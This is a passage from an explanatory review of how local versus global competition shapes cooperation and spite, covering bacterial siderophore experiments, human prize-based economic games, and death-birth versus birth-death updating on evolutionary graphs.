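Under global competition, the places that victims lose are open to everyone. Producers take few of these places when producers are rare, but about half when they make up half of the population. The experiment started at 50 per cent, where the model predicts almost no effect of scale. An experiment that started with 1 per cent producers would test the theory better, since only local competition should then allow producers to spread. Inglis and colleagues found that producers could increase from 1 per cent when they shared a tube with sensitive cells, but that trial didn't compare local with global competition.

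### Outside the test tube

In these experiments, the researchers chose which cells would found the next generation, so the results show what happens at a given relatedness and scale of competition, but not how often such combinations occur in nature. In an infection, bacteria compete locally within a patient and more globally when they spread to others. Griffin's team suggested that a control programme that reduces transmission could make competition more local and so select for fewer siderophores and milder disease, provided that relatedness stays the same. But if fewer strains reach each patient, the bacteria within a patient also become more closely related, which favours siderophores.

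Siderophore producers may also encounter cheats less often in nature than in these tubes. *Cheating and resistance to cheating in natural populations* describes the evidence for competition between cooperators and cheats in nature as limited. Some microbiologists also object that claims about cooperation in bacteria rest largely on mutants generated in laboratories. However, mutants without siderophores arise in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, and an experiment in mice supports the effect of relatedness for another trait, a form of chemical signalling called quorum sensing. *Microbial Primer* reports that *P. aeruginosa* that used quorum sensing outcompeted cheats in infected mice when relatedness was high and lost to them when it was low. That result concerns relatedness rather than the scale of competition.

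Toxin use in natural strains gives mixed support to the theory of spite. According to *Spatial structure maintains diversity of pyocin inhibition in household Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, strains from laboratories and clinics inhibit one another most when they are moderately related, but studies of other microbes from the environment have produced conflicting results. The peak at moderate relatedness could also have a simpler explanation. Close relatives share immunity genes, and distant strains may use different resources and so gain little from killing each other. To show that spite explains the peak, a study would also have to measure which strains replace the killed cells.

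In *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025) genotyped 75 pairs of aphids that had butted each other over feeding sites on bamboo leaves. The pairs had an average relatedness of 0.79, and 42 were clones, but neither the length nor the outcome of the contests depended on relatedness. Contestants were also about as closely related as random pairs, so the aphids didn't appear to single out more distant relatives. This resembles the fig wasp result, but the contests were short and caused little injury, so they are a poor test of whether local competition favours harming others when doing so lowers the actor's own fitness.

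Neither tube experiment shows whether the scale of competition matters or only its overlap with interaction. Cells that shared a tube interacted with one another, and under local competition they were also one another's main competitors. An experimenter could separate scale from overlap by pairing tubes that contain unrelated clones and letting each tube compete only with the other in its pair. Competition would then be local, but mostly between cells that had never exchanged siderophores or toxins. If only the overlap matters, siderophore producers should do better in this design than when they compete only within their own tube.

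## Do people cooperate less when they compete with their partners?

In the tube experiments, the strains stayed the same and only their numbers changed. People can change their behaviour without any selection: a player in a small group can stop helping the others as soon as they learn that only the group's best earner will get a prize. Experiments on people therefore test whether individuals adjust their behaviour to the scale of competition.

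### Prizes for the best in the group or in the room

Experimenters vary the scale of competition by changing how points turn into money, while keeping the game the same. They pay the players who earn the most points within each small group under local competition, and those who earn the most in the whole room under global competition.

Suppose twelve people are split into four groups of three and compete for four prizes. Everyone plays the donation game with both other members of their group, with b = 3 and c = 1. In one group all three cooperate and earn 4 points each. In the other groups nobody cooperates and everyone earns 0. If each group has one prize, all twelve players tie with their rivals and have a one in three chance of winning, so cooperating gives no advantage. If the prizes go to the four highest earners overall, each of the three cooperators wins one.

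But the global rule doesn't always make cooperation the best choice. If all four groups cooperate, everyone ties on 4 points, and a player who switches to defecting earns 6 and is sure of a prize. As in a mixed population, something else has to make helping worthwhile.

Biologists usually explain cooperation among unrelated people by reciprocity or punishment. In *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, West, Gardner and colleagues (2006) argue that local competition can undermine these explanations too. They added competition between partners to the prisoner's dilemma, the type of game that includes the donation game. Each player's success is then measured relative to their partners, who also gain from that player's cooperation.

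A short calculation illustrates the problem for reciprocity. Let a player's success be its own payoff minus a times its partner's, so that a is 0 if partners never compete and 1 if they compete only with each other. Two players who use tit for tat then have no reason to start defecting if the chance of another round is at least

(c + ab)/(b + ac).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1/3 when a = 0 and 0.71 when a = 1/2. Partners who never compete with each other therefore need to expect at least 1.5 rounds together, and partners with a = 1/2 need 3.5. If partners compete only with each other, no number of rounds is enough, as in Hilbe's groups of two.

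West and colleagues then had unrelated people play the prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes. As they had predicted, participants were less likely to cooperate when competition was relatively local. They conclude that people will cooperate most when small numbers of them interact repeatedly and compete for resources with large numbers of others. The experiment compared scales of competition, so it supports the claim about competing with many others, while the claim about repeated interaction in small numbers rests on the theory of reciprocity.

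### Fighting over what the group has made

Prizes for rank are artificial, whereas partners outside the laboratory often compete over something they produced together, such as the meat from a joint hunt. Barker, Barclay and Reeve (2012), in *Within-group competition reduces cooperation and payoffs in human groups*, point out that research on human cooperation had mostly dealt with goods that nobody can monopolise. With human participants, they tested a "tug-of-war" model in which group members can spend effort on increasing their own share of what the group produces. This competition made people cooperate less, and group members earned less as a result.

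An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Three people have 10 units of effort each, and every unit they put into joint work produces 2 units of food. If they divide the food equally and have no other use for their effort, each can put all 10 units into work and get 20 units of food. Now suppose that each person's share is proportional to the effort they spend on grabbing. Once all three spend two thirds of their effort on grabbing, nobody can get more food by changing only their own split between work and grabbing. Each person still gets a third of the food, but that is now only 6.7 units.

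A year later, the same researchers found that competition can also increase cooperation. In *Competition over Personal Resources Favors Contribution to Shared Resources in Human Groups* (2013), they considered people who divide their effort between personal resources and one the whole group shares, as animals do when they keep watch for predators. Two laboratory games supported their prediction that people contribute more to the group when they would have to compete for personal resources. A likely reason is that rivals' efforts cancel out when they compete for private goods, but nobody can take away a member's share of a common one.

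In both studies, people competed with members of their own group, but competition reduced cooperation in one and increased it in the other. So knowing who competes with whom isn't enough to predict how people will behave. It also matters whether cooperating creates more for rivals to seize or lets people put their effort into something rivals can't undo.

### Paying to harm a rival

If competition is local, harming a partner can be as useful as not helping one. In *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (Barker and Barclay, 2016), players could spend money to make others lose more. A cash prize went to the player with the highest payoff, either in each set of partners (the local treatment) or in the whole session. According to PsyPost, which interviewed Barker, 162 people took part, and those in the local treatment competed with two others.

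In a group of three, harming a rival doesn't always help a player, even when competition is local, because doing so also lowers the player's own payoff, and the player loses ground to the third member. Harm therefore helps most when the victim was in the lead. When players compete with everyone in the room, a player who harms one rival gains on that rival but loses ground to all the others.

Barker and Barclay found that people did more harm when competition was local. They found the same in a second study, where participants had to earn their money first because they might have been careless with money they were given.

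A third study let people harm either members of their own group or outsiders. When competition was local, they were more willing to harm members of their own group. Of the human experiments, this one comes closest to separating the scale of competition from its overlap with interaction, because competition was local whether or not the victim a player chose was a competitor. The result suggests that people directed harm at their competitors for the prize, even though experiments more often find that people favour their own group.

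### From spite to punishment

These studies each measured helping or harming, but not both. In *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, Cason, Riedl and colleagues (2026) let people choose between helping and harming in a game of indirect reciprocity, where those who help may receive help from someone other than the person they helped. The 156 participants, from the University of Amsterdam's subject pool, played in 26 independent groups of six.

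In each of 100 rounds, the computer randomly split the six members into three pairs, each with a donor and a recipient. The donor could help the recipient, hurt the recipient or do neither, which the researchers call snubbing. The screen labelled these choices "blue", "purple" and "green", so the wording didn't suggest that any was good or bad. Donors saw the last three decisions the recipient had made as a donor. They could also look up how the people affected by those decisions had behaved, to distinguish someone who had hurt a helpful player from someone who had hurt a free-rider. Recipients learned nothing about their donors, so they couldn't single them out for revenge.

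Players' pay depended on how their total points ranked, either within their own group of six or across several groups. According to the researchers' description of their data, nothing else differed between the treatments, and players earned 20 euros on average in both.

When players competed only within their group, they often hurt one another, both out of spite and to retaliate against people who had hurt others. When they competed across groups, they hurt others mainly to punish free-riding and rewarded those who helped, and cooperation increased. Local competition changed both how often players hurt one another and why. Part of the evidence is a classification of players by their behavior in the first 90 rounds. For example, indiscriminate punishers hurt others more than half the time regardless of their record, while retaliators mainly hurt those with a record of hurting.

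The prize rules explain this change well. If players compete within their group, a generous groupmate with many points is as much a rival as a selfish one, so players have little reason to spare the generous. If they compete across groups, hurting one of five groupmates removes only a small part of the competition. But if punishment induces a free-rider to help, everyone in the group, including the punisher, may earn more points than players elsewhere.

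Because average pay was fixed, this cooperation produced more points but no more money overall. A group that cooperated under global competition took its extra euros from other groups. Under local competition, a group's total pay was the same however its members behaved, so their choices affected only each member's share.

Other experiments also suggest that the aim of punishment depends on who competes. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* describes players who punished those they saw as threats to their own advantage. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, group members played a prisoner's dilemma together and could pay to punish one another. They spent no more on punishing cooperators when their group competed with another than when it didn't (p = 0.76). This null result can't exclude a small effect, but it gives no sign that rivalry between groups turns members against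 their own cooperators.

### A little inequality between close rivals

Competition also depends on how much there is to win. Krupp and Cook (2018), in *Local Competition Amplifies the Corrosive Effects of Inequality*, varied both the stakes and the scale of competition in a game with 1,205 participants. As Krupp describes it in The Conversation, people played in pairs and chose to be nice or nasty. Two nice players shared the points at stake, and a nasty player took everything from a nice one. Two nasty players got into a fight, which cost the pair 100 points. The resulting payoffs were:

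| Points at stake | Both nice | One nice, one nasty | Both nasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 each | 0 and 0 | −50 each |
| 10 | 5 each | 0 and 10 | −45 each |
| 90 | 45 each | 0 and 90 | −5 each |

Under local competition, the researchers paid players who scored more than their partner. Under global competition, they paid those who scored in the top half of a group of 200.

The game is a version of hawk–dove, in which Morgan and Steiglitz had found that competing with one's partner increases the number of hawks. If players cared only about their average points, nice and nasty play would do equally well when 10 per cent of people were nasty with 10 points at stake, or 90 per cent with 90 points at stake. But if all that matters is beating one's partner, a nasty player never finishes behind, so being nasty is the better choice whenever there are any points to win.

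The results fit this reasoning. People were nice when nothing was at stake and became nastier as the stakes rose. They were most likely to be nasty, get into fights and lose points when competition was local, even when only 10 points were at stake. Inequality also led people to take more risks.

The effect of inequality in this game is hard to isolate because it combines two incentives. Higher stakes increase the reward for exploiting a nice player, but they also reduce what each player loses in a fight, from 45 points at the low stake to 5 at the high one. The comparison between local and global competition doesn't have this problem, because the payoffs in points are the same under both rules.

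Krupp uses the result to explain a puzzle about homicide in the United States. In both 1990 and 2010, states with more inequality had more homicides, but over those 20 years inequality grew while homicides fell. Krupp argues that wealthy people moved away from poorer neighbours and that globalisation spread competition more widely, so people had less reason to fight those nearby. This is possible, but much else changed in that time, and a game in which people lose points can't establish why homicides fell.

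In the essay *Competition Is Bad for Families but Good for Societies* (2018), Krupp describes work by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson on men who killed their brothers. The only cases they found in the ethnographic record came from agricultural societies where property passed down the male line, and most involved disputes over property or authority. Brothers in such societies compete for an inheritance that outsiders can't claim, which resembles local competition in the laboratory. However, we can't tell from these cases how often brothers with the same incentives lived peacefully.

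### Working out the rules, or sensing a rival?

In all the experiments that awarded prizes by rank, people who wanted money had a reason to help less or harm more when competition was local. Participants may have worked this out from the instructions. Alternatively, the prize rule may have triggered an evolved sensitivity to local rivalry, since people's main competitors lived nearby for most of human history. Barker told PsyPost that people have probably evolved to recognise the scale of competition, but that the experiments hadn't tested participants' motives.

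Both explanations predict more harm under local competition, so finding more harm doesn't favour either. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the signs of rivalry without changing the incentives, or change the incentives without creating rivals. Experiments on competition between groups have used both approaches. Most use a public goods game, in which people decide how much to keep and how much to contribute to a fund that benefits their whole group.

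Puurtinen and Mappes (2009), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, found that paying groups to compete greatly increased contributions, even though the groups changed each round and members had no chance to build trust. Competition between groups was no stronger than competition within them. Average earnings also rose, whereas in games with punishment the cost of punishing usually exceeds the gains from cooperation. *Exploring Group Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods* used the same basic game with four rules for adjusting players' earnings according to whom they were compared with. Competition between groups had the greatest effect there as well.

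But a prize for the winning group separates partners from competitors and also gives partners a shared incentive, because each member's contribution helps the whole group win. In a tournament across the whole room, a partner's gain barely hurts the helper's chances of winning, but it doesn't improve them either. These experiments therefore show that shared incentives promote cooperation, and they support the claim about overlap only indirectly.

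Shared incentives may increase cooperation even without rivals. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* reports that non-competitive thresholds increased cooperation as much as competition between groups did. With a threshold, a group benefits by reaching a fixed target instead of by beating another group. In their commentary on that work, Majolo and Romero (2018) describe the usual competition experiment, where the group with the largest total contribution wins. If a target increases cooperation as much as a rival group does, the money is enough to explain the increase, without any special response to rival groups.

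Evidence on rivalry without money is mixed. Burton-Chellew and West (2012) reported in *Pseudocompetition among groups increases human cooperation in a public-goods game* that people cooperated more when their groups competed but the result didn't affect their pay. In an essay for the Leakey Foundation, Stuart West writes that even putting people in red or blue T-shirts tends to make them cooperate more with those in the same colour. Payment incentives can't explain these effects, but the effects concern loyalty to a group more than hostility to a close competitor.

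*Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* gives less support to this view. Its participants first played ten rounds in groups that competed without any material reward. They contributed 3.4 tokens on average, and contributions fell from 4.5 to 2.4, a decline typical of ordinary public goods games. In the next ten rounds, when winning brought a material reward, the average was 7.3 and contributions rose from 6.1 to 7.7. All participants played the rounds in this order, which could have influenced the difference, but order is unlikely to explain a rise of this size because contributions in such games usually fall with repetition.

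People didn't follow the incentives perfectly in that experiment. No player could improve on contributing nothing in the unpaid rounds and all 10 tokens in the paid ones. The share of people who contributed nothing rose from 11 to only 36 per cent over the unpaid rounds, and the share who contributed everything rose from 31 to 55 per cent over the paid ones. This looks more like people gradually learning the incentives than responding automatically to rivalry.

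Some people harm others even when they have no prize to win. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* puts the rate of intentional spite at 8 per cent or lower. Only 56 per cent of participants who had acted spitefully reported it accurately, so some may have misunderstood the game and others may have hidden what they did. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others without gaining or losing anything themselves. Most did either no harm or as much as they could, and most were consistent over time. Money can't explain why some people did harm and others didn't, since their own earnings weren't affected. But neither study compared local with global competition, so these differences could reflect personality rather than whom people see as their rivals.

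The strongest evidence that people respond to more than the prize rules comes from *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*. Participants in 51 countries played a contest between an attacker and a defender, who each started with 10 units of money. Each unit was worth one minute of the average wage in their country. Both players chose how much to invest and lost that amount regardless of the outcome. If the attacker invested more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had kept. For example, if the attacker invests 5 and the defender invests 4, the attacker ends with 11 units and the defender with none. If neither invests, each keeps 10.

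Each person made 27 decisions as an attacker and 27 as a defender, without learning the outcomes. Nobody earned extra for doing better than people from their own country, but the study found that people invested more in contests against members of their own group than against outsiders and strangers. The pattern appeared across the 51 countries, in different communities in Kenya and in online samples from the United Kingdom. It didn't depend on whether people trusted and cooperated more with their compatriots. In some other species, territory owners are similarly more aggressive to neighbours than to strangers.

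Incentives could still play a part, because the best investment depends on what the opponent is likely to do. Someone who expects a compatriot to attack harder has good reason to defend harder. Finding the pattern in many countries also doesn't prove that it evolved. Children everywhere compete with siblings and classmates long before they compete with strangers abroad, so people could learn from experience to treat those nearby as rivals.

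## Why does it matter whether death or birth comes first on a graph?

Neighbours on a graph are partners in the game. Whether they are also each other's main competitors depends on the update rule, which determines how one individual replaces another. Two rules are common. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Under birth-death updating, the whole population competes to reproduce, again with chances proportional to fitness, and the winner's offspring replaces one of the winner's neighbours at random. Fitter individuals reproduce more under both rules, which differ only in the order of events.

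A long ring shows why the order matters. Everyone plays the donation game with the two individuals beside them, and cooperators fill one half of the ring and defectors the other. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs around one of the two borders are:

| Inner cooperator | Border cooperator | Border defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under birth-death updating, this border moves only when the offspring of one border individual replaces the other. The defector has the higher payoff, so it reproduces more often, and defectors tend to replace cooperators. Both individuals receive help from one cooperator, but only the cooperator gives help, losing c for each of its two neighbors. The defector's payoff is therefore higher by 2c, however large b is.

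Under death-birth updating, the border moves only when one of the two individuals beside it dies. If the border defector dies, the border cooperator competes with the inner defector for the empty place, with a payoff of 1 against 0. If the border cooperator dies, the inner cooperator competes with the border defector, with a payoff of 4 against 3. The cooperator has not helped the defector it competes with in either case. Its lead is b − 2c both times, so selection favours cooperators if b/c exceeds 2, the number of neighbours each individual has.

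Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that, on a large graph of degree k, weak selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds k, but never under birth-death updating. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that on a regular graph, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, weak selection doesn't favour cooperation under birth-death updating for any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

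The difference was puzzling because the order of events hardly matters in a large mixed population. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, called it "especially troubling", since natural populations don't strictly follow either rule. Modellers adopt such rules to keep the mathematics manageable, so whether cooperation can evolve shouldn't depend on which one they choose.

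### Counting births and deaths

A strategy spreads if the individuals using it have more births than deaths. Under birth-death updating, an individual's chance of reproducing rises with its own payoff, and its chance of dying rises with its neighbours' payoffs, because their offspring may land on its place. On a regular graph, its births minus its deaths are proportional to

its own payoff − the average payoff of its neighbours.

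Under death-birth updating, everyone is equally likely to die. An individual has more births than deaths only if it wins more than its share of the vacant places next to it, and its rivals for those places are its neighbours' other neighbours. Under weak selection, births minus deaths are therefore proportional to

its own payoff − the average payoff two steps away.

"Two steps away" means wherever a two-step random walk along the graph ends. One walk in k returns to its start, so this average includes the individual itself. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same comparison decides the outcome of death-birth updating on graphs of any shape.

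These payoffs depend on how often cooperators live near other cooperators. Let s₁ be the probability that an individual one random step from a cooperator also cooperates, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way for two and three steps. At zero steps, the probability is 1. Per game, a cooperator expects bs₁ − c, its neighbour expects bs₂ − cs₁, and an individual two steps away expects bs₃ − cs₂. Cooperators then have more births than deaths if:

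- under birth-death updating, b(s₁ − s₂) > c(1 − s₁)
- under death-birth updating, b(s₁ − s₃) > c(1 − s₂)

When selection is weak, strategies are arranged almost as if individuals replaced one another by chance. If a cooperator's neighbour was born after the cooperator, the neighbour's parent was a random individual next to the neighbour's site, so it lived two steps from the cooperator or was the cooperator itself. The neighbour is therefore as likely to cooperate as a random individual two steps away, and in a large population s₁ equals s₂.

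The same reasoning applies to any two different individuals, so s₂ would equal s₃ if no walk returned to the cooperator after two steps. But one walk in k does return, and a cooperator is certain to resemble itself but not its neighbours. Similarity therefore falls by (1 − s₁)/k between the second and third steps.

With these values, b drops out of the first condition, leaving 0 > c(1 − s₁), which can never hold. The second condition becomes b/k > c, or b/c > k.

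As an example, take a large graph of degree 4 on which half the population cooperates. According to a formula that Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, give for graphs without triangles, a cooperator's neighbour then cooperates with a probability of 2/3. With c = 1, the average payoffs per game are:

| Steps from a cooperator | Probability of cooperating | Payoff if b = 3 | Payoff if b = 5 | Payoff if b = 50 |
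|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 32.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 32.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 2.25 | 28.50 |

Cooperators always earn a third of a unit less than their neighbours, because a larger benefit raises both payoffs equally. But they earn more than individuals two steps away once the benefit, b, exceeds 4.

According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, which covers all graphs where everyone's links have the same total weight, birth-death updating favors cooperation in a finite population if −(N − 1)c − b > 0. Dividing the left side by N − 1 shows that cooperators have a disadvantage of c + b/(N − 1), the same as in a mixed population where everyone plays everyone. Living on such a graph therefore doesn't help cooperators under this rule.

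These results are exact only in the limit of weak selection. Allen and colleagues tested the death-birth result in simulations with 100 individuals, where cooperating reduced a cooperator's fitness by 2.5 per cent, a reduction that biologists have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The predicted thresholds were still highly accurate.

### Where the losses fall

Hauert and Miękisz describe competition under birth-death updating as global, because everyone competes to be the next parent, and competition under death-birth updating as local, because only the neighbours of a vacant place compete for it. This description seems to contradict the results for groups and bacteria, in which global competition helped cooperators.

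The contradiction disappears because, under birth-death updating, a rise in one individual's fitness harms only its neighbours overall. Every other individual becomes slightly less likely to be the next parent. But those not linked to the successful one also become slightly less likely to be replaced, because their neighbours are less likely to reproduce, and the two effects cancel. The successful individual's neighbours still lose because its extra offspring replace them.

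Under death-birth updating, the extra offspring take vacant places that others could have filled, so those others lose out. On a square grid where each individual has four neighbours, the losses fall on eight individuals, none of whom is a partner, whereas under birth-death updating they fall on four partners.

In *Social evolution in structured populations*, Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli (2014) point out that, in general, competition has a narrower radius in the step where individuals are chosen from the whole population. The scale of competition must therefore describe where losses occur, not the size of the pool from which a parent is chosen.

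Hauert and Miękisz attribute the difference between the two rules to whether competitors are also partners, which they tend to be under birth-death updating but not under death-birth updating. Their simulations of the snowdrift game on a grid of 10,000 individuals support this. Under death-birth updating, the grid had more cooperators than a mixed population where competitors don't play each other. Under birth-death updating, the grid had more cooperators than a mixed population where competitors play each other, but when cooperating required a large sacrifice, it had fewer than a mixed population where they don't.

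But overlap is only part of the explanation. If diagonal neighbours also count on the grid, k is 8, and some of the individuals who compete for a vacant place are partners. The critical ratio on a large grid is still k, because the derivation above doesn't assume that an individual's neighbours are unconnected to one another. When two partners share a neighbour, each one's success leaves fewer places for the other, so helping harms the helper directly. The remaining losses then fall on individuals who are less similar to the helper, and the two effects cancel. The critical ratio depends on how similar those who lose places are to the helper on average, counting the helper itself as one of them.

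### When payoffs affect survival

In everything so far, payoffs affected reproduction. If they affect survival instead, the results for the two rules are reversed.

Under death-birth updating, individuals with low payoffs are now more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the vacancy. An individual's chance of dying depends on its own payoff, and its chance of reproducing depends on how often its neighbours die. Its success is again its payoff minus that of its neighbours, so cooperation can't evolve.

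Under birth-death updating, every individual is equally likely to reproduce, and the offspring tends to replace a neighbour with a low payoff. An individual is then safe if it does better than the parent's other neighbours, who live two steps away from it. For a large graph of degree k, the results for all four combinations are:

| | Payoffs affect reproduction | Payoffs affect survival |
|---|---|---|
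| Death-birth updating | Cooperation evolves if b/c > k | Never |
| Birth-death updating | Never | Cooperation evolves if b/c > k |

Cooperation can therefore evolve if payoffs affect the second event, whether that is birth or death. Under death-birth updating, selection can favour sharing food that lets a neighbour raise more young, but it cannot favour giving a warning call that saves the neighbour's life, even if the two are equally valuable. Taylor and Irwin found a similar difference in groups with surviving parents.

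Real help may affect both events. Débarre and colleagues let the benefit and the cost each be split between the two events in any proportion. If the population is large and offspring can't replace their own parent, their formula for the fixation probability implies that selection favours helping when the part of the benefit that affects the second event exceeds kc. With k = 4, b = 10 and c = 1, cooperation evolves if half of the benefit affects the second event, but not if only 30 per cent does. Under these conditions, it doesn't matter which event the cost affects. If offspring can replace their own parent, altruism does best when the cost affects the first event.

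Spite, by contrast, is most likely to evolve when it affects the first event, because the victim's neighbours then gain, including the individual that did the harm. Débarre and colleagues found that spite also needs a small population to evolve.

### Rules in between

Zukewich and colleagues combined the two rules. At each step, their model uses death-birth updating with probability δ and birth-death updating otherwise, with payoffs affecting reproduction in both cases. A share δ of the competition is then with individuals two steps away and the rest is with neighbours. Since competition with neighbours removes the benefit from the condition but keeps the cost, cooperation evolves if

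b/c > k/δ.

Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, study the same mixture for mutants whose fitness doesn't depend on a game. They also give δ a biological meaning through an ecological model in which some individuals die of causes unrelated to their neighbours and leave a vacancy, while others lose their place to a neighbour's offspring. If the two kinds of event are equally common, δ is 1/2, and the critical ratio for the donation game would be 2k.

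Zukewich and colleagues conclude that pure birth-death updating is a special case, because mixing in any death-birth updating makes cooperation possible. This is correct, but a small amount makes little practical difference. With four neighbours and one death-birth step in a hundred, the benefit of cooperation would have to be more than 400 times its cost.

In social learning, people can also keep their own strategy. Under imitation updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to fitness. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* reports that Ohtsuki and colleagues' threshold for this rule is k + 2.

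Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, extended this idea by giving the current occupant of a place a weight w, and its neighbours together a weight of 1 − w. The occupant has no say when w is 0, as in ordinary death-birth updating, and never changes strategy when w is 1. In a large population, cooperation evolves if

b/c > k(1 + w)/(1 − w).

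The occupant's weight, w, makes partners compete in two ways. An individual must outdo a neighbour to take its place, and it keeps its own place more easily if it does better than its neighbours. Under imitation, the occupant counts as much as each of its k neighbours, so w is 1/(k + 1) and the formula gives k + 2.

All these thresholds equal k divided by the share of competition that takes place two steps away:

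| Update rule | Share of competition two steps away | Critical b/c | Critical b/c if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1 | k | 4 |
| Imitation | k/(k + 2) | k + 2 | 6 |
| Half death-birth, half birth-death | 1/2 | 2k | 8 |
| Occupant has weight 1/2 | 1/3 | 3k | 12 |
| Birth-death | 0 | none | none |

This strongly supports the claim that cooperators do better when they compete less with their partners. In the island model, more dispersal separated competitors but also made partners less related. Here, each rule replaces individuals with copies of their neighbours, so under weak selection the similarity between neighbours is the same for every rule, and the rules differ only in who competes with whom.

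In small populations, too much weight on the occupant rules out cooperation. Wang and Szolnoki found that with 36 individuals and four neighbours each, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation once this weight, w, exceeds 7/9. Under weak selection, a moderate reluctance to change strategy always hinders cooperation, although some earlier studies had suggested that it promotes it.

### Judging success against the neighbours

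People may also compare themselves with their neighbours before any competition for places begins. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, added this to death-birth updating. In their model, fitness depends on

own payoff + λ × the average payoff of the neighbours.

A positive λ, which the paper calls assimilative comparison, means individuals benefit when their neighbours do well. A negative λ, or contrastive comparison, means they are worse off when their neighbours do well, as they might be if they felt envy.

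On a large regular graph without triangles, the general formula reduces to a critical ratio of (k + λ)/(1 + λ) when λ is above −1. With four neighbours, the ratio is 3 for λ = 0.5, 4 for λ = 0 and 7 for λ = −0.5. At λ = −1, fitness depends only on how much better an individual does than its neighbours, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Partners are then rivals again, even though they still don't compete for the same vacant places. In the experiments on people, prizes for beating one's own group created the same kind of rivalry.

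A positive λ lowers the threshold in a different way, by making a partner's gain directly increase the helper's fitness. The model therefore assumes that neighbours share an interest, as in competition between groups.

Xiong and colleagues also let λ differ between individuals. In networks with a few highly connected members, a single person who makes such comparisons can shift the threshold, and the effect grows roughly in proportion to that person's number of neighbours. They then searched seven networks for the values of λ that made cooperation easiest, and found values that brought the critical ratio below 0.5 in all of them. A ratio below 1 means that selection favours helping even when the helper loses more than the recipient gains. But the average λ in these solutions was above 30, so the neighbours' payoffs counted more than thirty times as much as an individual's own. Xiong and colleagues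 acknowledge that nobody has fitted λ to data on real people, so these values are mathematically possible but not known to occur in practice.

### Kin selection on graphs

The condition b/c > k looks like Hamilton's rule with 1/k in place of relatedness. Graph theorists noticed the resemblance, but mostly treated the effect of graphs as a separate explanation for cooperation, which they call network reciprocity. In *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* (2007), Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter contrasted kin selection theory, which emphasises relatedness between individuals, with evolutionary graph theory, which emphasises how space divides a population. They argued that inclusive fitness explains the results for graphs too.

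The critics objected to reading 1/k as relatedness and to treating the payoffs b and c as the benefit and cost in Hamilton's rule. A payoff is only the first effect of an act, and Hamilton's rule also has to include the resulting changes in competition.

The example with four neighbours shows what 1/k measures. Half the population cooperates, and a cooperator's neighbours do so with a probability of 2/3, which is a third of the way from chance to certainty. Their relatedness is therefore 1/3, not 1/4. It is also 1/3 at two steps and 1/6 at three. Under birth-death updating, a partner's gain of b comes at the expense of that partner's neighbours, who are two steps from the helper. The inclusive fitness effect is

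−c(1 − 1/3) + b(1/3 − 1/3) = −2c/3.

This is the −c(1 − r) that Taylor found for the island model, and the benefit disappears for the same reason.

Under death-birth updating, the losers are two steps from the partner and so three steps from the helper. The effect becomes

−c(1 − 1/3) + b(1/3 − 1/6) = −2c/3 + b/6,

which is positive if b/c exceeds 4. Dividing the partner's net value of 1/6 by the 2/3 that multiplies the cost gives 1/4. So 1/k is the relatedness of neighbours after subtracting the effects of competition.

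Zukewich and colleagues also use kin selection to explain the difference between the update rules. Competition among kin makes helping harder to favour under death-birth updating, although they hold that it has no effect because everyone is equally likely to die. If the losses fell on the whole population, selection would favour helping once b/c exceeded 3. Competition for vacant places raises the threshold to 4 because some of the losers are relatives.

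Grafen and Archetti generalised this accounting using "circles of compensation". An individual's first circle contains those who could supply its replacement, and its second circle contains those who could have supplied its parent. For every life cycle, they found a balancing distance at which losses cancel the advantage of living among relatives. Selection can favour harming neighbours if the losses fall closer than this distance, and helping them if the losses fall further away.

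When one individual dies at a time, the balancing distance is the first circle. Under birth-death updating, losses also fall in the first circle, so help brings no advantage, whereas under death-birth updating they fall in the second circle. When all adults die together, as in the island model, the balancing distance is the second circle, and losses also fall there if help increases the number of offspring. If some adults survive, the balancing distance moves closer to the first circle, which explains why overlapping generations favour help that increases the number of offspring.

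Overlap alone also has trouble explaining what happens on a graph without triangles where all adults die at once. There, an individual's offspring compete with those of individuals two steps away, none of whom is a partner. Partners and competitors are as separate as under death-birth updating, yet selection never favours cooperation, because individuals three steps from a cooperator are as similar to it as those one step away. Separation helps cooperators only if it also makes those who lose out less similar to the cooperator than its partners are.

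The two schools agree on the threshold. According to a University of Exeter statement (2014), Débarre and colleagues' study shows that the competing approaches "mainly correspond to different viewpoints of the same questions". One viewpoint focuses on who gives benefits and the other on who receives them.

But some differences remain. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that death-birth updating can also describe a person who decides to change strategy and copies a neighbour. "Relatedness" then means that people resemble those they learned from, who need not be family. The approaches also differ in scope. Allen and colleagues' method applies to any two-player game, but they give an inclusive fitness interpretation only for the donation game.

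## How does the result differ between types of graph?

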